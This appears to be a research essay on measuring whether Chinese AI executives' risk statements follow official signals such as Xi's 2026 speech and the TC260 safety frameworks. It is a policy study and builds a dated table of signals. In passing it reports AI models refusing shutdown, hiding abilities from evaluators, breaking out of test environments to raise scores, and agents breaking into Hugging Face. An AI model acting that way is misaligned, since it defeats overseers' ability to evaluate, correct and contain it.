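# Measuring whether Chinese executives' AI risk language followed official policy signals

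## What the question asks and how Chinese policy signals work

Officials and AI companies in China both publicly discuss the risk that AI could escape human control. A September 2024 safety framework, developed under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, described such a scenario. Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Communist Party, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). On December 3, 2026, the developer DeepSeek published a risk policy that listed loss of control (失控, *shikong*) among its four key risks, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The question is whether company leaders talk this way because officials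 did.

Suppose state media publish a summary of a leadership meeting that includes one sentence on the risks of AI. Six weeks later, the chief executive of a Chinese AI company tells a conference that people could lose control of the technology. The executive may have been responding to the summary, or an accident at an American laboratory may have alarmed both the leadership and the executive. The executive may also have held the view for years and happened to give a speech that month. The order of events is consistent with all three explanations. No published study appears to have fully tested whether the leaders of Chinese AI companies follow such signals, so an answer has to start with how signals travel and what would count as a response to one.

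### From the leadership to the company

An official signal is a dated public text or act by a Party or state body that indicates what the authorities now favour, permit or discourage. The most authoritative signals come from the general secretary, the Politburo (the two dozen or so leaders around him) and the Central Committee, which has about two hundred full members. The Central Committee's full meetings, called plenums, make decisions that guide policy for years. *Read the CCP's policy priorities* (2025), from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, describes the Party as supplying a skeleton that the state must flesh out. The state here means the State Council, which is China's cabinet, and the ministries and regulators below it. The time they take to respond varies. After the July 2024 plenum, the State Council released an urbanisation plan in under two weeks, but the first draft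 of a law on private business did not appear until October. A researcher who assumes one standard delay between signal and response will therefore miss some responses.

Politburo study sessions are more frequent. An academic or government expert lectures the leaders on one subject, and the general secretary speaks. The choice of subject can show what the leaders consider important, according to CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), a translation with commentary from a Washington think tank. Outsiders normally get only a summary from state media. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates one such summary, of an April 2025 session that was the first on AI since 2018. Technology in general comes up much more often. *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026), from the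 consultancy Trivium China, puts it at roughly a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023. This makes it hard to infer influence from dates, because almost any speech about technology falls within a few weeks after a signal.

A fixed formulation (提法, *tifa*) is an approved political phrase whose exact wording, and any change to it, carries meaning. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the research organisation RAND, explains that officials repeat a new formulation word for word to show loyalty. This practice, called *biaotai* (表态), makes announcement and repetition a cycle of call and response. A phrase gets its standing from the leader or institution behind it and from its place in Party documents, not from how often a speech repeats it. Wang criticises analysts who draw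 political conclusions from word frequency in a single speech, and the same criticism would apply to counting "loss of control" in one executive's keynote.

Wang is writing about officials, though, whose Party superiors watch for compliance. Private executives may behave the same way, but a study has to test that rather than assume it from how officials behave.

Executives can pick up the official vocabulary through regulation, without reading Party documents. The CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, turn broad aims into rules. TC260, a standards committee associated with the CAC, then writes the technical requirements. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe this process for the generative AI rules of 2023. Companies must also file a model with the CAC before they can legally launch it, so their lawyers and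 engineers work with the official terms whatever the chief executive thinks. Slogans spread less formally. Singer and Sheehan call "AI+", the campaign to spread AI through the economy, a "policy meme", meaning an ambition that leaders announce and everyone below them can attach projects to.

Chinese executives discuss AI risk at events run by industry associations and at state-backed conferences. In April 2026 Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, spoke at a Beijing meeting of the Internet Society of China and called for AI to develop on condition that it stays controllable (可控, *kekong*), according to 环球网's *周鸿祎谈AI风险* (2026). The CAC runs the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, according to the podcast Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) reports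 that Shanghai planned as early as 2019 to use the World AI Conference to carry out national AI policy. Samm Sacks, who attended in 2026, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments from Stanford, that speakers there gave policy guidance "that companies will interpret and may benefit from aligning with". An executive who talks about controllable AI at such an event is partly responding to what the organisers asked for, so the same words would be more informative in an unprompted interview.

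Chinese companies and scholars also influence regulators. The CAC's draft rules of April 2023 would have required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate. Singer and Sheehan write that scholars objected in print, Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was softer. Alex Colville of the China Media Project (2025) found that 10 of the 17 Chinese companies that signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024 had contributed to standards that the CAC released the following March. Those standards had been in preparation since at least February 2024. A company and a regulator may therefore use the same phrase because the company helped to write it, and the company may have known it a year before the public did.

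### Reasons to echo and reasons to keep quiet

Chinese law gives executives one reason to stay close to the Party line. Article V of the law on promoting the private economy requires private businesses and the people who run them to uphold the Party's leadership, according to MERICS. Official favour can bring state money and a hearing with policymakers, but also supervision. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that provincial authorities screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leadership, and that some of its staff surrendered their passports. They suggest that companies which once had wide latitude on frontier AI safety may now hesitate to depart from the Party's implicit norms. Some executives also hold political posts. Zhou is a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body. In that role he proposed a plan for the AI industry in March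 2026 with security as one of its six "forces", according to China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026).

An executive who warns too loudly about AI takes a risk. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) writes that Beijing has dismissed some foreign warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and regards calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* reports that the Party is also concerned about public anxiety over AI and jobs, which gives company leaders little reason to add to the alarm. Much of the silence about AI risk, however, has nothing to do with Beijing. *Unmitigated?* (2026) reviewed public statements by the world's 100 largest companies and found that 32% acknowledged no AI risks and few mentioned misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Asia Society's *Reporting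 Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, so they may have little to say about it.

These pressures make single statements hard to interpret. On September 17, 2026, two months after Xi's speech, a journalist asked Eric Xu, rotating chairman of Huawei, about American developers' calls to slow down. Xu replied that Chinese developers needed to speed up until they could feel the risks themselves, according to IT之家's *华为徐直军回应"美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发"* (2026). His answer fits well with a newer official line that Rao (2026) had described three days earlier in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, though it seems to ignore the July signal. Xu also asked for a balance between developing AI and managing its risks, which is similar in meaning to an established Party formulation about integrating development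 and security. He may instead have been giving his honest view of a gap in computing power, which he mentioned in the same answer.

### One word for safety and security

A search for "AI safety" in Chinese texts returns several different subjects, because 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) offers a rule of thumb: safety is about harm the system does to its surroundings, and security is about harm that threats in the surroundings do to the system. An AI agent deleting its user's files by mistake is a safety problem, while a thief copying the model is a security problem. The term 人工智能安全 (AI *anquan*) covers both. Zhao wants engineers to use a separate word, 安保, for security. The proposal leaves existing laws and standards unchanged, and it doesn't resolve the ambiguity in speeches executives have already given.

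Official usage of the word is broader still. The English version of the December 2024 pledge uses the phrase "AI safety and security", which some Western readers took as a sign of agreement on catastrophic risk. Colville disputes that reading by pointing to the CAC's standards, which list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Rao reports that in September 2026 China's minister of state security named six principal risks from AI, including the threat to the political regime. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) mapped the terms that surround "safety" in American, European and Chinese policy texts and found different associations in each. The Chinese texts connect security aims with social stability, information control and technological self-reliance.

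Zhou's April speech shows how this can distort a count. He recommended security agents (安全智能体) that would protect companies from the risks of other agents. Zhou founded a security company, so this is at least partly a sales pitch. A program that counted 安全 near "AI" would record it as concern about AI risk.

### What counts as tracking

Executive risk language means statements about harm from AI made by a founder, chief executive or other senior leader of an AI company, or in the company's filings. Tracking means a change in that language that comes after an official signal, follows its wording, and would not have happened without it.

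Executives' language must change after a policy signal to count as following it, so showing this requires statements from before and after the signal. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes how three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, promising to set thresholds for severe risks. The CAC's framework appeared four months later, so its publication could not have prompted them to sign.

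To suggest that an executive followed a policy signal, the executive's words must resemble the signal's in a way that is hard to explain otherwise. "Controllable" is weak evidence, because it has appeared in Chinese AI policy for years and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, as Rebecca Arcesati notes in the DigiChina forum. The pair "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), from Xi's July speech, would be much better evidence, because an executive is less likely to have come up with it independently.

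The hard part is establishing a counterfactual, because nobody can observe what an executive would have said without the signal. A researcher has to estimate it from a comparison group of speakers or terms that the signal should not affect. In an invented example, Chinese executives mention loss of control in 2 of 20 speeches before a signal and in 8 of 20 after it. If American executives go from 5 of 20 to 11 of 20 over the same months, the two rises are equal and the figures are no evidence that the signal had an effect. If the Americans stay at 5, the evidence is far stronger, though some other event inside China could still account for the rise.

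Zhou's remarks in March and April 2026 easily meet the first requirement, because in January Xi had raised loss of control at a Politburo study session on future technologies. But Zhou's wording doesn't match Xi's well, and as the founder of a security company, he would very probably have promoted AI security that spring anyway.

### Copying, permission and persuasion

If a study finds tracking, people might draw any of three conclusions, which they often confuse. In *copying*, executives adopted the official words, whether or not they believed them. In *permission*, executives already believed that AI could escape control, and the signal made it safer to say so. In *persuasion*, the signal changed what they believed. All three fit the definition of tracking, because in each case executives would not have used the words without the signal. So a finding of tracking cannot settle whether the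 leaders of Chinese AI companies actually fear losing control of AI, and answering that question requires other kinds of text.

Copying is the easiest response to detect. Researchers can look for official phrases repeated word for word in annual reports, joint pledges and prepared speeches at state-backed conferences. Lawyers and public relations staff often help write these texts, so the wording reveals little about what executives believe.

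To show that a signal gave an executive permission to voice an existing belief, a researcher needs a record of the belief from before the signal, perhaps in an old interview, a remark to a foreign audience or a technical paper. A view fits this explanation if it first appears in obscure places and moves to prominent Chinese ones after the signal, still in the speaker's own vocabulary. Thorbecke mentions a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy". A technical paper is a good source for this purpose because its main readers are other engineers. But the paper can support permission only if it predates the signal the researcher is studying.

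Persuasion requires the most evidence: an earlier statement of a different view, a later unscripted one, and preferably conduct that involves some sacrifice. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, to test whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. Under DeepSeek's December policy, an internal committee must approve the release of its more capable models' weights, the files that let anyone run them. A company that only wanted to sound right could have made statements without acting on them, as some do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that by November 2025 none of the three Chinese signatories had published the safety framework they had promised at Seoul, and that this failure was not unique to Chinese companies. Yet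 DeepSeek's measures may also be preparation for stricter rules. They came after both Xi's speech and the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The measures are fair evidence that DeepSeek takes the risk seriously, but it is hard to tell from them who convinced it.

### The order of work

The steps of a test depend on one another, and the order protects against some easy mistakes.

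1. List the official signals and their dates before reading what executives said. Otherwise it is tempting to pick whichever signal happens to precede an interesting speech.
2. Collect executives' statements from before and after each signal, including the dull ones that never mention risk.
3. Code each passage for its frame, meaning the way it presents the risk: as content control, misuse, loss of human control or a matter of legal compliance. A bare search for 安全 or 可控 cannot do this.
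4. Count the coded passages relative to how much each person or company said, since a talkative executive will use every term more often.
5. Compare the language before and after each signal, and set the change against a comparison group.
6. Try to explain the result without the signal, for example by an accident abroad, a new product or a forthcoming regulation.

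## Listing and dating the official signals

The researcher should finish the list of official signals before reading any executive's statements, so that the statements don't influence which signals are included. If a signal turns up after the list is closed, the researcher should report the results both with and without it.

The list also needs a written inclusion rule. One workable rule is to include every public text in which a top leader, a central Party body, a regulator or a ministry's own think tank discusses harm from AI, whether the text is alarming or reassuring. Researchers who care about AI risk tend to remember the warnings. If they list only those, they could mistake an executive's silence for independence when the executive might be following reassuring official signals.

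### What to record

Each entry needs two dates, one for the event and one for the publication of its text. The Third Plenum of July 2024 closed on the 18th, and the full text of its decision came out on the 21st. Most companies first see the wording when it is published, so the publication date is usually the better start for the event window. The event date is still needed because companies whose staff attended the event or helped with the drafting may react sooner.

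The list has to give each signal's wording in Chinese, because official translations can remove the phrase a study is looking for. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference that countries should 筑牢安全底线, roughly "build a solid safety bottom line". The official English in the bilingual text, Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), is "strengthen the line of security", so a search for "bottom line" finds nothing. Translations can also give one Chinese term two English names. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses 衍生 for risks that spread from AI into society, and its English table of contents translates the word as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.

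A signal's intended audience matters because a warning at Davos may be diplomacy. The audience for the governance frameworks is harder to identify, since the first two editions came out in both Chinese and English. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, judged that the second edition was mainly for a domestic audience. Its publishers released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. The first edition had also led to work within China. Within four months, TC260 had drafted a map of the technical standards needed to carry it out.

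To decide whether wording is new, the researcher has to compare it with older official texts. Press coverage is a poor guide, and even specialists can read too much into a stock phrase. In *AI Safety in China #20*, Concordia AI interpreted a national-security essay as suggesting concern about losing control of AI because the essay repeated the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable", which Concordia AI itself calls well known. "Controllable" is so ambiguous that the researcher shouldn't list the essay as a signal about loss of control.

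Finally, the list should record whether companies could see each signal coming. TC260 has published a framework every September, during the CAC's cybersecurity week. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes these annual updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without rushing out new binding law. An executive who talks about AI safety in early September may be preparing for the next edition. In that case, a simple comparison of dates would count the remarks as evidence against influence because they came before the signal.

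### The signals from 2023 to 2026

The table applies these rules to thirteen signals. An asterisk marks unconfirmed dates and wordings, which researchers should check against the original texts before relying on them.

| Signal and issuer | Event; text public | Wording on risk | Audience | New wording? | Expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo meeting | 28 Apr 2023; same day* | 重视防范风险 ("attend to preventing risks"), said of general AI* | Domestic | Yes | Meeting yes, AI sentence no |
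| National Security Commission meeting | 30 May 2023; same day* | 人工智能安全治理 ("AI safety/security governance")* | Domestic | Partly | No |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, Xi | 18 Oct 2023; same day* | 始终处于人类控制之下 ("always under human control")* | Foreign | Yes | Forum yes, initiative no |
| Li Qiang, premier, at Davos | 16 Jan 2024; same day* | AI needs a "red line" (红线)* | Foreign | Yes, for a premier | Speech yes |
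| Third Plenum, Central Committee | 18 Jul 2024; 21 Jul* | 建立人工智能安全监管制度 ("establish an AI safety oversight system")* | Domestic | Yes | Plenum yes |
| Framework 1.0, TC260 | 9 Sep 2024; same day | AI might seek to seize control from humans | Mainly domestic | Yes | First edition |
| Ding Xuexiang, vice-premier, at Davos | 21 Jan 2025*; same day* | Unchecked AI competition is a "gray rhino" | Foreign | Yes | Speech yes |
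| Politburo study session | 25 Apr 2025; 26 Apr* | 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应 ("technical monitoring, risk warning, emergency response")* | Domestic | Yes | No |
| Framework 2.0, TC260 and the national computer emergency centre | 15 Sep 2025; same day | 防范失控 ("prevent loss of control")* | Mainly domestic | Yes | Partly |
| Fourth Plenum, Central Committee | 23 Oct 2025; 28 Oct* | 加强人工智能治理 ("strengthen AI governance")* | Domestic | No | Yes |
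| Politburo study session | Jan 2026; summary only | 失控, of future technologies in general | Domestic | Yes | No |
| Xi at the World AI Conference | 17 Jul 2026; same day | 防范失控; 筑牢安全底线 | Both | Partly | Conference yes |
| Framework 3.0, TC260 | 14 Sep 2026; same day | 智能体行为失控 ("loss of control in agents' behaviour") | Mainly domestic | Partly | Yes |

The Third Plenum made the strongest domestic commitment of the period. *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's review of 2024, reports that the plenum classed AI safety as a matter of national security and public safety, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. *AI Policy in China*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that the official study materials on the decision, with Xi among the editors, emphasised preventing risks in advance. Neither account mentions AI escaping human control, so a company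 that set up a safety department after the plenum could be following it closely without using the word 失控 ("loss of control").

That scenario appeared two months later in a much less authoritative document, the first framework, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* dates to September 9, 2024. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) reported that week that the framework's scenarios included AI becoming autonomous and trying to seize control from humans. The second edition came out on the Monday of the 2025 cybersecurity week, according to MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025). Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the third came out at the opening of the 2026 week.

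Ding's remark in January 2025 shows why an entry should record what a warning was about. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, Ding called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a probable danger that people neglect, and compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. An executive who followed Ding would talk about responsible competition, or about safety as an aid to growth, and need not mention the risk of losing control of AI.

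A full study would add smaller signals. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* covers a new AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law and a standard on emergency response, both from autumn 2025. Xi's 2018 letter to the first World AI Conference mentioned "new issues" in law, security, employment, ethics and governance, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The 2024 conference issued a Shanghai Declaration that called for maintaining AI safety, and the 2025 conference issued a 13-point action plan on global AI governance.

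### Which signal came first in 2026

Xi's speech of July 17, 2026 looks like the ideal event for a before-and-after study because it was public, its full text is available, and it dealt only with AI. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in the DigiChina forum, calls it Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She notes that he had already given a warning at a Politburo study session in January, though it was about future technologies as a whole.

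The July speech contains Xi's first known use of the word, but he may have used it earlier. As Arcesati points out, his richest earlier remarks on AI came at study sessions, which outsiders know only from summaries. He may have talked about losing control of AI in April 2025, and the summary's editors may have left it out. The July speech is the first of these texts in which the word would have been hard to miss.

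Arcesati is also cautious about what the word meant. She thinks Xi was probably referring to misbehaving AI systems, and that his distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) may show concern about flaws in model design. But she isn't sure that China's leaders worry about alignment as the international safety community understands it. An essay published the day before the speech in the Party's top theory journal suggested a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power. If that reading is right, an executive could follow the signal by talking about people keeping their say in decisions, and a search for 失控 would miss it.

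Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China focused more on what regulators would do next. Xi had called for laws, risk monitoring and emergency response, and Schaefer expected more testing before release and stricter rules on which models companies could publish. She also noted that Xi remained committed to open-source AI. On her reading, companies following the speech would talk mostly about testing and compliance, but an executive who praised open models would also be following it.

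Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group found the order of Xi's speech notable. Leaders used to put safety at the end of their remarks or in a brief catch-all mention, she says, but Xi gave inherent and secondary risks a prominent place. She links the change to Chinese models approaching the frontier and to the leadership's wish to be credible abroad, and leaves open whether it is strategic or opportunistic. Safety was indeed the second of Xi's four points, but the word 失控 appears only once, in a clause near the end about keeping preventive measures up to date.

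Lu also mentions that Xi had given AI safety more substantial attention a few days earlier, at a national science and technology conference, which moves the start of the signal earlier. Another candidate is Premier Li Qiang's June 24 speech at the Summer Davos meeting in Dalian. OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that Li warned humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation. The official summary, Sun and Yu's *李强出席2026年夏季达沃斯论坛开幕式并致辞* (2026), published by Xinhua, is more restrained. In it, Li observed that technology was advancing faster than ever while its 不可控性, or uncontrollability, had risen markedly. He was describing innovation in general, and turned to AI governance two sentences later. The list entry should take its wording from the full speech, Li's *李强在第十七届夏季达沃斯论坛开幕式上的致辞（全文）*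 (2026), which was published the same day.

The date of the "first signal" depends on what the study counts as a signal. If Xi must use the word 失控 about AI, the date is July 17, 2026. If he may use it about technology in general, the date moves back to January. If the subject matters more than the speaker or the exact word, the first framework of September 2024 qualifies. The choice affects how executives' statements are classified. For example, Zhou Hongyi's call for controllable AI in April 2026 could have echoed the January session but not the July speech, which came later.

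The right date depends on the claim being tested. July 17 suits a claim that executives copied Xi's words about AI, while January suits a claim that Xi made it safer to talk about runaway technology. The researcher should choose a date before reading the statements, then repeat the analysis with the others. If the answer changes with the date, the evidence is too weak to support either claim.

Some of Xi's vocabulary appeared first in the frameworks, which complicates the dating further. "Inherent" (内生) risk was one of the two main categories in the 2024 edition. The 2025 edition also covered "derivative" (衍生) risks, such as those to employment and ethics, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar quoted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Sheehan and Singer report that Alibaba and Huawei both appear in the 2025 edition's acknowledgments. An executive's own engineers could therefore have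 picked up both terms ten months before the speech, which makes the pair a weaker marker of Xi's influence.

Framework 3.0 then repeated 50 consecutive Chinese characters from Xi's speech verbatim, from the call for laws and monitoring to the line about keeping AI under human control. Its preface borrowed another long passage and presented the document as part of the search for answers to the four questions Xi had posed in Shanghai. For this wording, the July speech and the September framework are one signal that companies received twice. A study that treats them as separate events will count some responses twice, and its "before" period for September will already include the effect of the July speech.

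### Grading strength

A plenum decision should count more than a remark at Davos. Signals could be weighted on a three-step scale based on Wang's point about the authority behind a phrase, but the evidence probably doesn't support a finer scale.

- Strong: the general secretary or the Central Committee addresses harm from AI directly and gives someone work to do, such as writing a law or building a monitoring system.
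- Medium: the general secretary mentions the risk without assigning work, another top leader raises it, or a regulator's committee issues guidance.
- Weak: a state think tank or an official expert committee discusses it.

On this scale, the Third Plenum and the July 2026 speech are strong signals. The January session is medium because, by Arcesati's account, Xi's warning covered future technologies in general. Li's and Ding's remarks at Davos and all three frameworks are also medium.

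The scale measures political authority, but a company may also feel pressure from rules it expects to have to meet. Although the frameworks aren't mandatory, Wen calls the latest one a yardstick that regulators can use to judge a company, and Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Ten days after the 2025 edition, TC260 was inviting organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. A safety engineer may care more about that standard than about anything said at a plenum. Whether a signal leads to a requirement for companies is therefore worth recording in a separate column. If executives' language follows signals that lead to requirements but not those with high political authority, compliance becomes the more plausible explanation.

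Two people should grade the strength of each signal independently, without having seen the executives' statements. Otherwise a signal will look stronger to them when a striking speech followed it.

### Grading novelty

Officials often change a policy without announcing it, which makes novelty harder to judge. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) built a benchmark for this problem from 1,000 pairs of earlier and later paragraphs in Chinese policy documents. Expert coders first decided whether both paragraphs governed the same programme or policy area. If so, they decided how the later paragraph affected the earlier policy.

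| Label | What the later text does | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Continues the policy with no material change | 255 |
| Expansion | Broadens coverage, resources or obligations, or makes the rules stricter | 171 |
| Restriction | Narrows coverage, relaxes obligations or makes the rules less strict | 176 |
| Reversal | Cancels or materially reverses the policy | 127 |
| Irrelevant | Concerns a different area of policy | 271 |

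The labels are easy to misread because a stricter rule counts as an "expansion" and a looser one as a "restriction". This affects the benchmark's main finding about AI. Chang and colleagues trained a classifier on the expert labels and ran it on pairs of AI-related policies from 1980 to 2024. For the Xi era, it labelled 1,147 pairs as expansions and 86 as restrictions, and they conclude that China's AI policy has not been the steady tightening that Western media often portray. The 86 restrictions suggest that some rules became narrower or looser. The 1,147 expansions don't show whether policy tightened, because a new subsidy and a new licensing duty would both get that label.

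Among the 65,311 pairs of texts from the Xi era, the classifier found 4,360 that were related, and in 71% of the related pairs the later text continued the earlier policy. That share partly reflects how the team selected its pairs, but it is still a good reason to presume that a new text repeats an old one unless its wording shows otherwise.

Experts find these judgments difficult as well. Two coders who independently labelled 119 pairs agreed on 75.6% of them. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, so the benchmark also reports Cohen's kappa:

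κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when coders do no better than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.527, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 48% of the pairs. The coders agreed more on whether two texts were related at all, with a kappa of 0.730. They agreed much less on degree, picking the same label in seven of the 20 cases where both chose among consistency, expansion and restriction.

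That last figure is a concern for any study that grades signals. Expert coders disagreed most on questions of degree, and whether July 2026 strengthened the official line or merely repeated it is one of those questions. A study should publish both coders' grades and check whether its result holds under each. Using a chatbot instead wouldn't have solved the problem. Four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored below 0.3 without special training, while the trained classifier matched the human coders at 0.524. Newer models may do better, but a study would have to test them against expert labels first.

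The classifier is a poor fit for this list. It was trained on policy directives, and the team keeps leaders' speeches in a separate collection. Its AI results also stop in 2024. The two questions suit the list well, but "expansion" should be split into two labels, one for more support and one for more control.

The July speech was strong as a whole, but applying the questions to each phrase shows that it was only partly new. If the wordings in the table are right, "always under human control" continues the initiative of October 2023, and monitoring, warning and emergency response continue the study session of April 2025. The new element is that Xi moved the warning about 失控 from future technologies to AI, which counts as an expansion towards more control. An executive who promised in August 2026 to keep AI under human control could therefore have been repeating the October 2023 initiative.

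Framework 3.0 also adds new material to the sentences it copies, including separate risk categories for agents and robots. According to the preface, AI that improves itself could develop beyond human prediction and control. A boxed passage describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment into external systems to raise their scores. These details would be better markers of influence than the copied passage because they weren't in Xi's speech. They are still imperfect, since the boxed passage draws on industry reports that executives could have read directly.

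### When signals conflict

In late 2025, there was more than one official view on loss of control. The framework published that September put human control first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI, and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. On November 24, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a 58-page report on AI safety that acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority.

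According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT based the ranking on each risk's severity, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control and self-awareness in very advanced AI as extremely severe, but unlikely in the near term and dependent on immature technology. It considered data leaks from chatbots in certain industries less severe but much more likely, and ranked them higher, at medium priority. CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

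The report carries more weight than an ordinary think-tank paper. Its four authors were affiliated with CAICT, an AI industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, according to the translation newsletter ChinAI. CAICT is also central to safety evaluations and companies' safety commitments, so AI developers deal with it directly. The report is a weak signal on the scale above, but some companies may have given it more attention than they gave a leader's remark at Davos.

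In the same month, an expert committee of the CAC's World Internet Conference published a report that discussed loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence and warned of risks to human survival. The senior officials at the conference did not take up the warning. Concordia AI observed that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety.

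These views are less contradictory than they seem. CAICT based its ranking on low likelihood and immature technology, so a run of real incidents would raise it under CAICT's existing method. The difference may also reflect the interests of two bureaucracies, since the industry ministry exists to promote industry and the CAC to regulate the internet. For the test, the cause of the disagreement matters less than its effect on what counts as following official signals. A founder who warned about loss of control in December 2025 was in line with the framework, while one who called it a distant problem, or arguably one who never mentioned it, was in line with CAICT.

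If all three count as following the authorities, no statement could count against the hypothesis. Each entry in the list therefore needs to record whether the signal raised or lowered the priority of a given risk. Researchers also have to name in advance the signal they expect each company to follow, and the kind of statement that would show the company ignoring it. A chip maker that works mainly with the industry ministry might reasonably follow CAICT, while a chatbot company that files its models with the CAC might follow the frameworks.

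September 2026 poses the same difficulty over a much shorter period. Concordia AI headlined its September 10 brief with the news that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks. Framework 3.0 followed on September 14, the same day Rao described Beijing's rejection of American calls to slow down. An executive who spoke that week could urge either caution or speed with official backing.

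## Collecting what executives said

Remarks on AI by two Huawei leaders became public that same week. On September 15, Huawei's internal forum released the transcript of a talk to new employees by Guo Ping, chairman of the supervisory board. Guo described AI as one of the company's biggest growth opportunities, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Sees AI as Major Growth Opportunity, Supervisory Board Chief Says* (2026). On September 17, Eric Xu answered the question about American calls to slow down. A study needs both sets of remarks to measure how often executives raise AI risk, but a search for statements about risk would find only Xu's.

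### Choosing companies and speakers

The researcher should fix the list of companies before looking at what anyone said. Thorbecke reports that Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 large language models in China, so a study can't follow every developer. The rule for choosing companies should have nothing to do with risk, because a list of companies known for their interest in safety would overstate how much the industry talks about it. One option is to take the fifteen developers whose models had the most users on a set date, then add a random draw from the government's register of generative AI services. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), a review for Concordia AI, reports that the register held at least 117 products by March 2024.

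A list fixed in April 2023, when the first signal appeared, would leave out DeepSeek, which did not yet exist. The researcher can add newcomers each year by the same rule, but should report them separately because they made no statements before the earlier signals.

Speakers are best chosen by role, such as founder, chief executive, chair or head of model development. When someone new takes one of these roles, the company's language can change without any policy signal. Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, made his first public appearance for Tencent at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on January 10, 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026). If Tencent's language changed that winter, part of the change may have come from Yao's own vocabulary. Comparing each speaker's statements with that speaker's earlier ones avoids this problem.

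### Counting the occasions to speak

For each speaker, the researcher collects every public statement about AI, including product launches and interviews about chips. The total is the denominator:

risk share = occasions on which the speaker mentions harm from AI ÷ all occasions on which the speaker discusses AI

A founder might discuss AI 10 times in the six months before a signal and mention risk twice, then discuss AI 40 times in the six months after it and mention risk eight times. A file containing only the risk remarks would show a fourfold rise, but the share of AI discussions that mention risk is 20% in both periods. The record should also include each statement's length, since a two-hour interview offers more chances to mention risk than a short greeting.

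Conference programmes affect the count too. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found 16 forums on AI safety and governance at the 2025 World AI Conference, only one more than the year before. But 2025 was the first year one of the conference's main sessions was explicitly about safety. The record should therefore note each session's topic.

The researcher should enter a zero for an executive who discusses AI for an hour without mentioning risk, but leave the entry blank for one who did not attend, since absence provides no evidence either way. For example, DeepSeek's entry for AGI-Next should be blank because the company did not attend. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* explains that DeepSeek was busy finishing a new model.

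### What a search for warnings can show

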